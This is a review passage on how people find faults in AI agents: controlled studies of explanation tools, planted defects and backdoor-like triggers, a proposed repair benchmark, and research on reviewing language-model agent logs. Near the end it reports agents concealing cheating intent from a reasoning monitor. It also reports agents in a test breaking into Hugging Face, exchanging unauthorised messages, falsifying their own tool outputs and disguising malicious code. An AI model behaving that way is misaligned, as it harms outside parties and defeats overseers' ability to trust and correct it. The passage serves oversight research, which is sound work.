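More people in the review group than in the comparison group found each of the ten faults, and recall was significantly higher for both types of fault. The published list appears to swap the types of two faults. It classes an impossible immortal as a valuing error, and a predicted win after the agent's own nexus has fallen as a state-prediction error. If the analysis used the same labels, the separate figures for each type are slightly wrong, but the overall scores are unaffected.

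The researchers exaggerated all but one of the faults. In the exception, three futures had identical purchases in the top lane, but one had a marine fewer there than the others. The two lanes in Tug of War are independent, so the troops in that lane should have been the same in all three. At least one person in the review group found this error, and nobody in the comparison group did. One fault is too little evidence to tell whether AAR/AI helps with errors of natural size, but the result, like the pilots, suggests that such errors are very hard to see.

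### The claim of "almost six times as likely"

Khanna and colleagues report that people using AAR/AI were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio of 5.9, not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of finding a fault are the number of people who find it divided by the number who do not. If 20% of one group and 10% of another find a fault, the first group is twice as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is 0.25/0.111, or 2.25.

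Average recall differs by a factor of about 2.9, from 0.080 to 0.233. The odds ratio calculated from those two averages is about 3.5, well below the published 5.9. The published figure is probably higher because it averages over individual faults, some of which hardly anyone in the comparison group found. If eight of the 33 people in the review group and one of the 32 in the comparison group find a fault, the odds ratio is 9.9. If two people in the comparison group find it, the ratio is 4.8. The unexaggerated fault has no odds ratio because the comparison group's odds of finding it were zero.

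"Nearly three times as many faults" therefore describes the result better. The absolute figures are even more useful to someone deciding whether to use the procedure. Under these conditions, people who used AAR/AI missed about 77% of the faults, compared with 92% for people who did not.

Khanna and colleagues think scores were low partly because the two-hour sessions did not leave enough time to complete the task, and they note that both groups had the same limit. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the missed faults, but the study did not test whether people would have found many more in a longer session. An organisation that relied on one such reviewer would still miss most of these errors, even after the researchers had enlarged them and removed most of the tree. The score also gives all ten faults equal weight, whether or not they could have changed the agent's purchase.

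### Labels

The researchers added labels to AAR/AI because their earlier sessions suggested the procedure made people search more consistently, and they hoped naming problems would strengthen this habit. They also wanted to know whether people would notice patterns across separate faults.

The 33 people in the review group could write whatever they liked. More than 120 labels referred to the game, such as one about a nexus's health, and a similar number referred to AI or its explanations, such as "bad prediction". More than 80 simply grouped problems under names like "problem2". Some people wrote that they were bored or had run out of time.

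Scores correlated positively with labels about AI (0.54), counting or arithmetic (0.50), and the game (0.46). The other kinds of label had small negative correlations. One of the more successful participants reported that the marines the agent predicted would be on the field added up to nine, but the picture showed only six. Another reported that the opponent's damaged nexus was back at full health one state later. Khanna and colleagues compare this kind of checking to an audit, and suggest that labels may have helped people explain the errors to themselves.

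The correlations do not show that labelling helped. Someone who has just found a miscount will naturally label it as one, so the discovery may have prompted the label. People who submitted more reports also had more chances to write labels and earn points. Nobody used AAR/AI without the label box, so the study cannot separate the box's effect from that of the questions. Khanna and colleagues rightly present the benefit of labels as a hypothesis.

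### Workload and time

The researchers expected AAR/AI to make the task feel harder, as the most successful explanations had in their four-tower experiment. But the groups did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings used from the NASA workload questionnaire, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.88. The researchers left out the physical demand rating because the study was online.

The review may still require extra effort. Only 51 of the 65 participants completed the questionnaire. With that many, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort.

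The review group spent significantly more time on both decisions (p = 0.025 for round 8 and p = 0.013 for round 15), but did not report significantly more time pressure. Khanna and colleagues say further studies must establish whether AAR/AI adds mental load and, if so, whether that load is useful scrutiny or wasted effort.

The extra time also complicates the main result, because people who look for longer will probably find more, whatever procedure they follow. Everyone had the same limit of 40 minutes per decision, but participants in the comparison group could stop after ten for the same payment. The review group had to answer more questions about each problem and finish a row before moving on.

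If AAR/AI works by keeping people at the task, it is still useful, because assessors who would otherwise stop too early will find more faults. But a much simpler instruction, such as asking people to check every row and spend at least half an hour, might have the same effect. A comparison group with a fixed working time would have shown how much the review adds beyond keeping people working longer.

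### What the experiment establishes about the review

Random assignment makes it likely that the version of AAR/AI in this study caused people to find more of the listed faults. Both groups had the same pruned tree, exaggerated errors and short sessions, so these do not undermine that conclusion, but they do limit its scope. It applies to two decisions by one agent in one game, assessed by people who already knew that the agent had lost and had been asked to find what was wrong.

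Both decisions that participants examined contained several faults, so no participant could have correctly concluded that the agent's reasoning was sound. A procedure that encourages people to report problems does well when every decision has faults. A test pilot would not have that assurance, and on a decision without faults, the same encouragement might lead people to reject good reasoning.

Participants also did not have to decide when to let the agent act for them. Khanna and colleagues conclude that combining explanations with a process like AAR/AI is important for informed decisions about when to follow an agent. The experiment measured only how well participants found faults. Finding faults should help with those decisions, but the assessor must also judge how often a fault will recur and how much damage it could do.

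No independent replication of the experiment appears to have been published, nor does any study that tests the questions, the row order and the labels separately. The same research group used the procedure again in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), where ten people ranked six deliberately altered agents that played a generalised form of noughts and crosses. Participants reviewed whole games instead of single decisions and ranked the agents well overall. Because all ten used the procedure, the study shows that people can apply it to another game, but not that it improved their rankings.

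The team that designed AAR/AI also built the interface, chose the faults and scored the reports. According to Oregon State University, DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the project, extended its support for a year because of the results. Another laboratory could test the procedure more cheaply by starting with its simplest component. One group would work through the tree row by row and another would move through it freely, both with the same form and the same amount of time.

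## Other tests of whether explanations expose or repair faults

In the AAR/AI experiment, the researchers looked for errors that their agent already had and then enlarged them. Other researchers plant a defect in an agent and test whether people can find it using an explanation. Because they created the defect, they know what it is, and they can choose one that is hard to see in ordinary play. A recent proposal is to measure how well an agent performs after someone has used an explanation to repair it.

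### A Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at descending aliens from behind three barriers. They masked the ship on one agent's screen, so that agent never saw its own position. After a long training run, it scored about as well as the normal agent. Other kinds of blindness had been too easy to spot or had made no difference. An agent that could not see bullets hid under the barriers for most of the game, while one that could not see the barriers learned where they were.

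The explanations were counterfactual states. A generative network redrew the current screen with a small change that would make the agent choose a different action. The flawed agent could not see the ship, so moving the ship would not affect its choice, and the ship stayed in place in every screen redrawn for that agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) later compared this method with a newer one on a flawed and a normal Space Invaders agent. In its example images, neither method moved the ship for the flawed agent, but both sometimes changed it for the normal one.

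Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people who were not machine learning experts. Participants played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play one full game. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied 20 screens, ten from each agent, each shown beside a changed version with the differences highlighted. For every screen, they ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a chart of their total ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

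Half of the participants saw the generated screens, and the other half saw real ones. A program chose each real screen from 25 million recorded screens by finding the closest match in which the agent had acted differently.

| Correct answers | Generated screens (30 people) | Retrieved screens (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent, before explanations | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
| Flawed agent, after explanations | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
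| Exact flaw, before explanations | 0 | 0 |
| Exact flaw, after explanations | 18 (60%) | 5 (17%) |

The rise from 57% to 90% is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives two very different p-values for it, 0.0011 and 10⁻⁹, but both come from a test for separate groups, and here the same people answered twice. A test for paired answers gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on how many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The two groups also differed clearly after the explanations (p = 0.0006 by Fisher's exact test). Both groups had a second chance to answer and a chart of their own judgements, so these do not explain why the generated screens worked better.

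The fall from 63% to 47% could be chance (p = 0.14), but it plausibly happened because the closest match, even among 25 million screens, often differed in many ways at once. In one example the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. The generated screens may have helped people more because they changed less, even though they were rated less realistic than real screens (an average of 4.00 out of 6, compared with 4.97).

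None of the 60 participants identified the exact flaw from the videos, although guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers. People evidently did not expect an agent to be unable to see its own ship. One participant in the group with retrieved screens had noticed that the barriers were more damaged on the ship's side and suspected that the agent could not see them. This participant said the final charts corrected that assumption.

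The task was still much easier than finding an unknown fault. Participants knew that one agent had a kind of blindness, and they had four objects to choose from. The explanation also suited the defect, because an object that never changes is a direct sign that the agent ignores it. The same screens might reveal little about an agent that sees everything but has learned to value the wrong things. Olson and colleagues also adjusted the generator to make changes more visible for the flawed agent, which may have helped people tell the two agents apart.

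### Frogger agents with different weaknesses

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, planted defects that did affect play. In their version of Frogger, a frog must cross a road and then jump across a river on floating logs to reach a lilypad. They trained a well-tuned agent and two with weaknesses. The first weak agent saw cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of moves. The second lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, while the other agents lost 200. It never jumped onto a log and stayed on the near side of the river until a car hit it or its moves ran out.

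The researchers made 11 types of video summary. Some showed only the situations an agent valued most or least, or those where it was most or least certain what to do. Others showed common or rare situations, or a mixture. Each participant saw six types and used each one to judge all three agents. Participants answered questions about where each "player" spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was.

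Among the 77 participants whose answers were included, no type of summary gave people an accurate picture of every agent. People who saw only the lowest-valued situations underestimated the well-tuned agent. Summaries that mixed opposites, such as common and rare situations, generally gave a more accurate picture of the two more capable agents. A summary with one clip of each kind worked poorly and left people the least confident, perhaps because half of its clips showed rare situations or moments of uncertainty.

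Participants tended to think that the agent with the heavy river penalty needed practice everywhere. Sequeira and Gervasio call this a mistake, since the agent's real difficulty was jumping onto the logs. But they scored the practice question by comparing people's answers with the places where the agent died, and it never died in the river, so someone who correctly answered "the river" would have made the score worse. The agent's fault was its aversion to water, which led to the deaths on the near side. A study that plants a fault needs to score answers against the fault itself, or it may penalise a correct diagnosis.

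### Searching for a hidden trigger

People who watch a fixed summary cannot ask for the clip that would settle a question. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a tool that lets them search recordings of an agent driving on a simulated highway. The user chooses a start, an end and an optional constraint from menus, and the tool turns these choices into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A request for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind a car at some point, and finishes in lane 4 becomes:

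$$\text{lane 1} \wedge \text{behind} \wedge F\,\neg\text{behind} \wedge FG\,\text{lane 4}$$

$F$ means "at some point", and $FG$ means "from some point until the end". The program searches the recordings for stretches that satisfy the formula. Users do not see the formula, and people without training in logic coped well with the menus. In a test, 38 people answered six questions that asked them to match searches with clips or descriptions. About 90% chose the right answer on four of the six.

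A second study used a car with a planted trigger. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for the trigger while thinking aloud. Eight used the search tool, and five used 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They practised with their tool on another faulty agent, watched two videos of the colliding car, proposed triggers, and then used the tool to test their proposals. An exact final answer earned 3 points, and a partly correct one earned 1. In the first round, including the exact trigger among several proposals earned 2 points.

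| Result | Search tool (8 people) | Fixed summary (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first proposals | 2 | 4 |
| Average score for first proposals | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |

The group with the fixed summary made better first proposals, but this is weak evidence that summaries are better for forming hypotheses. Everyone made those proposals after watching the same two videos and before using either tool on the colliding car. The summary group also made more proposals per person (1.8 compared with 1.25), which gave them more chances to include the right one. With so few people, the difference between four of five and two of eight could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Amitai and colleagues suggest that practice with the tools may have influenced people's ideas. The summary group stayed close to the kinds of triggers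 in the practice task, while three people with the search tool proposed new ones, such as the car's speed.

The difference in final answers is even less certain (p = 0.57), but the recorded sessions suggest how searching could help. Three people in the summary group found the exact trigger but gave it up for a broader answer. To tell whether the trigger was being above a car in lane 2 or in any lane, they needed to see clips of the agent above a car in other lanes. One person with the search tool requested those clips, found no collisions that fitted the broader explanation, and kept the exact one. People with the summary had to hope that a suitable clip would appear. Several of them became less confident because they could not find evidence against their ideas.

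The planted trigger also favoured the search tool, because the tool's menus included both parts of the answer, "lane 2" and "above". In the usability test, people had asked to search by speed and by distance from other cars, which the menus did not allow. If the trigger had been a speed, people could have found it only by noticing a pattern in clips they had requested for other reasons.

### Ranking deliberately altered agents

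All of these studies used one to three agents, so they cannot show how small a difference between agents an explanation can reveal. Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State wanted to measure this, so they had ten people rank six altered agents. They borrowed the idea of "mutants" from software engineering, where programmers add small errors to a program to see whether their tests catch them.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, Dodge (2022) compares an explanation to a microscope. A good microscope separates two points that are close together, and an explanation with high *resolution* lets people distinguish two agents of nearly equal quality. Watching a single game may be enough to tell a beginner from an expert, but not to tell two experts apart.

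The agents played a game won by the first player to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. For every square, an agent's network estimated the chances of winning, losing and drawing, and the agent scored the square by subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning. The explanations displayed these scores over time, on the board, or in order from best to worst. These displays could reveal weaknesses that a game's result would not. For example, a well-trained agent gives very low scores to illegal moves, so a high score for an occupied square suggests that something is wrong with the agent.

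Researchers can score a ranking by counting the agents in the right place or by measuring how far each agent is from its true place. These scores can differ greatly. If a participant ranks the best of six agents last but keeps the other five in order, no agent is in its correct place, although 10 of the 15 pairs are still ordered correctly.

Dodge reports that telling apart agents of similar quality required explanations with higher resolution. The study does not show how much the explanations helped, because every participant had them and could also see who won each game. To measure an explanation's resolution, researchers would need a second group that watched the same games without it. They could then find the smallest difference in quality that each group could reliably detect.

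### Repair as the measure

Someone can identify a flawed agent without knowing how to fix it. Gyevnar and Towers count task completion as a measure of teamwork but not of debugging. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes to fill this gap with EvalXRL, a benchmark that would measure an explanation by how well the agent performs after a repair.

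A language model, which Rachum and colleagues call the *coder*, would make the repair. The coder receives a deliberately broken agent, its source code and one explanation method, with instructions and software for using that method. It can run experiments, ask for more explanations, change the code and retrain the agent. When it submits a repair, a separate program measures the agent's performance in a copy of the environment that the coder cannot alter. The coder has no internet access and does not have to say what was wrong.

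The score is the share of the lost performance that the coder recovers:

$$\text{repair score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

$P_{\text{broken}}$ and $P_{\text{post}}$ are the agent's performance before and after the repair, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the performance of an agent that never had the defect. The "clip" operation sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

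Two controls help to interpret the repair score. In the *no-method baseline*, the coder gets the same agent and code but no explanation method. The main result for each method is its *lift*, which is its repair score minus the baseline's. In the *cheat oracle*, the coder gets a plain description of the defect, which shows roughly how well the coder can do when it does not need to diagnose the defect.

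One proposed defect is in an agent that hunts for treasure on a six-by-six grid, where large treasures are worth 10 and small ones 1. The designers set the agent's discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. Suppose the agent can reach a small treasure on its first move or a large one on its fourth, but not both. The large treasure should be worth 10 × 0.99³ = 9.7, but the broken agent values it at 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27 and takes the small one. Reward bars would show that the agent places almost no value on the distant treasure, which might lead the coder to check the discount factor.

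Now suppose that the agent without the defect averages 8 points per game and the broken one averages 2. These invented results show how the scoring works:

| What the coder receives | Points after repair | Repair score | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation method | 5.0 | 0.50 | – |
| Reward bars | 6.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Saliency maps | 1.4 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Description of the defect | 7.4 | 0.90 | +0.40 |

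With the saliency maps, the coder has made the agent slightly worse. The formula gives −0.10 before clipping, but the clipped score is the same as for a repair with no effect, so Rachum and colleagues plan to report the unclipped score too.

They expect at least one explanation method to lower the repair score for some defect by drawing attention to a real symptom rather than the cause. They also expect different methods to help with different defects, and the oracle to score below perfect because a known fault can still be hard to fix.

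Rachum and colleagues describe only a design and leave the first trial to a follow-up paper. They cite earlier work in which an explanation method supported repairs. For example, Tappler and colleagues raised a highway agent's total reward by up to 273% without retraining it, but they tested only one explanation method.

The design would score saliency maps, video summaries and reward bars on the same scale, and a fluent but useless explanation would produce no lift. It also avoids the problem in the Frogger study, because the researchers do not need to decide which description of the fault is correct.

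A coder can make a good repair without understanding the agent. It could notice the unusual discount factor in the code, replace it with a standard value and retrain, without looking at the agent's behaviour. If it did this in most of the baseline runs, the baseline score would be close to 1, and even an excellent explanation could add little. Rachum and colleagues chose defects that they believe require reasoning about behaviour, and some of these defects involve no coding error. In one, an agent that learned to cool a data centre in summer has to work in winter. Explanations should be able to add more in such cases.

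The results will also vary between runs, and Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of defect and method. If repair scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.25 would require about 24 runs with the method and 24 without. They intend to set the number of runs after a pilot.

### A language model in place of a person

Recruiting skilled engineers to repair dozens of broken agents, several times with each explanation method, would cost far more and take much longer than using a language model. Rachum and colleagues also argue that the results would matter in their own right, because language models increasingly do engineering work. They cite a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that the main users of deployed explanations were engineers debugging their own models. If a company wants a language model to repair its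 agents, that model is the intended user of the explanations.

The results may not apply to people. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a language model reads structured text differently from how people read pictures. They propose using the benchmark as a filter, arguing that a method that does not help the coder is unlikely to help a human engineer. This assumption is doubtful for visual explanations. People who looked at the redrawn Space Invaders screens could see that the ship never moved, but a coder might miss this if it interprets images poorly or receives them as long lists of numbers. The filter would then reject a method that had helped 18 of 30 people identify the exact flaw.

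The evidence on whether language models respond as people do is mixed. Rachum and colleagues cite De Bona and colleagues, who found that language models reproduced people's conclusions about explanations, and Gao and colleagues, who warn that the models do not always reproduce the spread of human behaviour. Rachum and colleagues plan to compare the coder's verdicts with those of about 12 people who have software engineering experience. These people would answer questions about the agent without repairing it, so that their programming skill does not affect the result. A group that small could reveal major disagreements but would not establish that the coder is a reliable substitute for people.

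The coder may also recognise a defect from its training data, since large models were probably trained on text about common reinforcement learning bugs and even the explanation methods. Comparing each method with the baseline removes some of this advantage, but an explanation can add little when the coder already recognises the defect. Rachum and colleagues plan to test what the coder can guess from a description alone and include new combinations of defects. They also want to repeat the tests with models from other developers.

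The instructions that come with a method could also affect its score. A clear guide with good examples might raise the score of a mediocre explanation, so each score applies to the method and its instructions together. The researchers propose publishing the instructions, inviting each method's inventors to improve them, and comparing long and short versions.

Related tests on language models give a further reason for caution. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or flaw, and investigators try to discover it. Rachum and colleagues describe three sets of results:

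- **AuditBench**, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), gave tools to a language model acting as the investigator. Tools that scored well on their own often failed to help it.
- **Pando**, by Zhong and colleagues (2026), compared tools that inspect a model's internal workings with simply questioning the model, on the same budget. Most of the tools did no better.
- **ALMANACS**, by Mills and colleagues (2023), had a language model predict another model's behaviour with and without explanations. No explanation method did better than having no explanation.

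These results support including a strong no-method baseline. They also show why a lift of zero would be hard to interpret. The explanation may contain nothing useful, or the coder may have ignored or misread it. The cheat oracle can partly separate these possibilities. If the coder fixes the agent with a description of the defect but not with the explanation method, its programming skill is not the problem. Researchers could then have a human expert write down what the explanation reveals about the agent and give that account to the coder. If the coder then succeeds, the explanation contained the necessary information and the coder had failed to extract it.

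## Reviewing the records of language-model agents

A *language-model agent* works through a task by writing text and calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model reads each result before choosing the next action. It does not usually calculate a value for every available action, so there are no values to display as reward bars. An assessor deciding whether to rely on the agent has to work from the record of what it did and wrote.

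Many organisations depend on this kind of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems studied by Pan and colleagues relied mainly on human evaluation. In 68%, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person can read ten steps closely, but some records contain millions of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

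### What the record contains

The log lists the agent's actions and the results that its tools returned, but the assessor has to infer the reasons for those actions. Many agents also produce written reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they act. After the task, the same model or another one often writes a summary of the run.

None of this text is linked to the agent's choice as directly as well-computed reward bars, which add up to the value that the agent uses to choose. Written reasoning can help cause an action, because the model reads its own text as it continues, but other things can influence the model without appearing in the text. A summary written at the end cannot have influenced the earlier actions.

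Even a description of a single action can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising agents that browse the web. It displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. One participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

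An assessor needs to know whether an agent's written reasoning reflects what drove its actions. Two separate questions are whether a person can find the decisive step in a long record and whether a summary or viewing tool improves the person's judgement.

### How far written reasoning explains an action

Researchers can test written reasoning by adding something to a question, such as a hint, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it when it changes the model's answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when reasoning models relied on a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

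At that rate, an assessor learns very little when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model relies on a hint in half of its answers, mentions it in 20% of those, and never mentions it in the others. A mention would then prove that the model relied on the hint, but the absence of one only lowers the probability from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%.

Another approach is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, it probably did not depend on that part of the text. The results vary with the model and the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) suggests that a weak model may need the written steps to reach an answer, while a stronger one can rely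 on them less. If so, written reasoning could become less informative as models improve, at least on tasks they find easy.

The same review describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had been given an answer and produced plausible reasoning to support it, but that reasoning did not match the computation the researchers traced. A reader could not have detected the mismatch from the text alone.

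Most of this evidence comes from questions with a single answer. An agent's record gives reviewers more chances to check the reasoning. If the agent writes that it is changing a file because a test failed, the log should contain the failed test. But even if the test did fail, that may not be why the agent changed the file.

Training can also make an agent's reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues used a second model to monitor the reasoning of agents that cheated on their tasks. *One Faithful Pass* recounts that, under too much optimisation pressure, the agents learned to hide their intent in the reasoning text while they continued to cheat. Penalising every suspicious thought may therefore remove such thoughts from the record without making the agent more honest.

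Readers also make mistakes. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that people form incorrect accounts of how a model's reasoning unfolded. The study intervened on individual steps to measure their causal influence, which gives a firmer standard for judging those accounts than another reader's opinion.

### Finding the step that mattered

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company supervise three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer.

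In the aquarium task, the agent often guessed at the decisive step. In six runs, it could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents could pay a different price. Only two people noticed. The system had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

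These failure rates describe the person and the agent together, so they do not measure how well people read records. Participants were also doing several tasks at once, although many of them expected to use such an agent that way. Some saw a warning sign and did not act on it. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, controlled the errors more closely. Their 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant experienced three conditions, in which the agent's code was correct, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or had a defect that failed them.

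People readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not expose these defects, and some found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

Suppose an agent writes a function that counts the days between two dates, and the function fails only when the dates fall in different years. If every test uses dates from the same year, the record will contain a sensible plan and passing tests. Reading the record more carefully may not help, because no test in it triggers the fault, so the assessor has to think of the missing case and run it.

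In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular users of AI said they judged it mainly by visible results. One had started checking more carefully only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes similar habits among professionals. Four software engineers in one study became less engaged as a task progressed, and 17 developers interviewed for another said they used spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews.

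### What summaries and viewing tools add

Few controlled studies compare how people review agent records with and without an aid. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that relatively few evaluations of language-model agents study human oversight. Their second and third experiments are among the closest to the controlled comparisons needed.

The second experiment compared three summaries of completed runs. A *flowchart* showed the sequence of actions. A *citation* summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also open the full record.

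The counts below follow from the published percentages. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

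The specification did best, but this is weak evidence that its format was responsible. Each summary covered different questions, so the specification's wrong answers may have been easier to spot. Even if all the verdicts were independent, a difference between 15 and 9 out of 23 could be due to chance (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test). Nobody worked from the full record alone, so the experiment also cannot show whether any of the summaries helped.

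People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart shows the plan more prominently than the misreading. Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other summaries made the agent's answers seem more certain than they were.

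The researchers wrote these summaries by hand, and a model's summary might omit the assumption that matters. The summaries also relied on the agent's record, so a requirement was marked as met in the specification if the record indicated that the agent had met it, even if this was false. Such a summary can help an assessor notice a missing step, but it repeats any false claim the agent made about a step.

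For the third experiment, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident with it that the agent was right. With 12 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. But the result is not good evidence that people judged better, and the extra confidence could make them less likely to ask for a second opinion.

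Another type of tool lets people test a suspected step. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, which displays the messages between several agents and lets a developer edit an earlier message and rerun the agents from there. If the run then succeeds, the edited message may have been the decisive step. Because language models can act differently on each run, the developer would need to run both the original and edited versions several times to be sure.

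In the first part of AGDebugger's evaluation, six people, most of them experienced in developing agents, used it to summarise the errors in two failed runs. In the second and main part, participants spent 30 minutes debugging one failed run with all of the tool's features. This design can show how developers look for faults and what they choose to edit, but not whether the tool helps them find more faults, because no group worked with only the log.

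An aid could also help by reducing how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. Studies of viewing tools could report how much review is needed to reach a given reliability, alongside accuracy and time. They could also test whether people judge records better when they first write down what should happen, as they do in AAR/AI.

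### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technology news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's initial account that the agents had wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was by then calling for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how they arose, and it soon had the chance to attempt one.

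METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three reviewers who spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without permission. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could address the AAR/AI questions about what happened and why, but OpenAI's planned changes were outside their scope.

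The reviewers first checked how much of the record they were missing. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI then provided a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author.

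This check changed the findings as well as the reviewers' confidence in them. They discovered only with the larger set that some agents had falsified the recorded results of their own tool calls. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to have printed "SPOOFTEST", and the agent confirmed in its reasoning that this was a successful test, which helped to expose the false entry. All the cases the reviewers found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

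A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers and tagged every reason for joining that it detected. It tagged 97 agents as seeking information about or access to the *scorer*, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. It tagged 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers.

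At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so the tags alone cannot show which motive mattered more. The model also assigned each agent a main motive: the scorer for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Based on this and other evidence, METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, which differs from OpenAI's first account. The reviewers warn that the two motives were often hard to separate and say they did not have time to check the classifications closely.

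The tags also describe what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused them to join. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That training could have made them respond to other agents' requests regardless of their own stated reasons, but the reviewers' scope did not include the training.

The written reasoning gives stronger evidence about what the agents knew. In a sample of transcripts, agents often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An action log could not have shown that the agent knew this. The reasoning is weaker evidence that agents lacked a particular aim. Searches found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by humans, but an agent could have had that aim without writing it down.

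The searches also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with known weaknesses. The reviewers delegated most of the analysis to it because they could not read over a thousand very long transcripts themselves, and it produced more than a thousand pages. It missed a large amount of data in an early draft of one chart, invented differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

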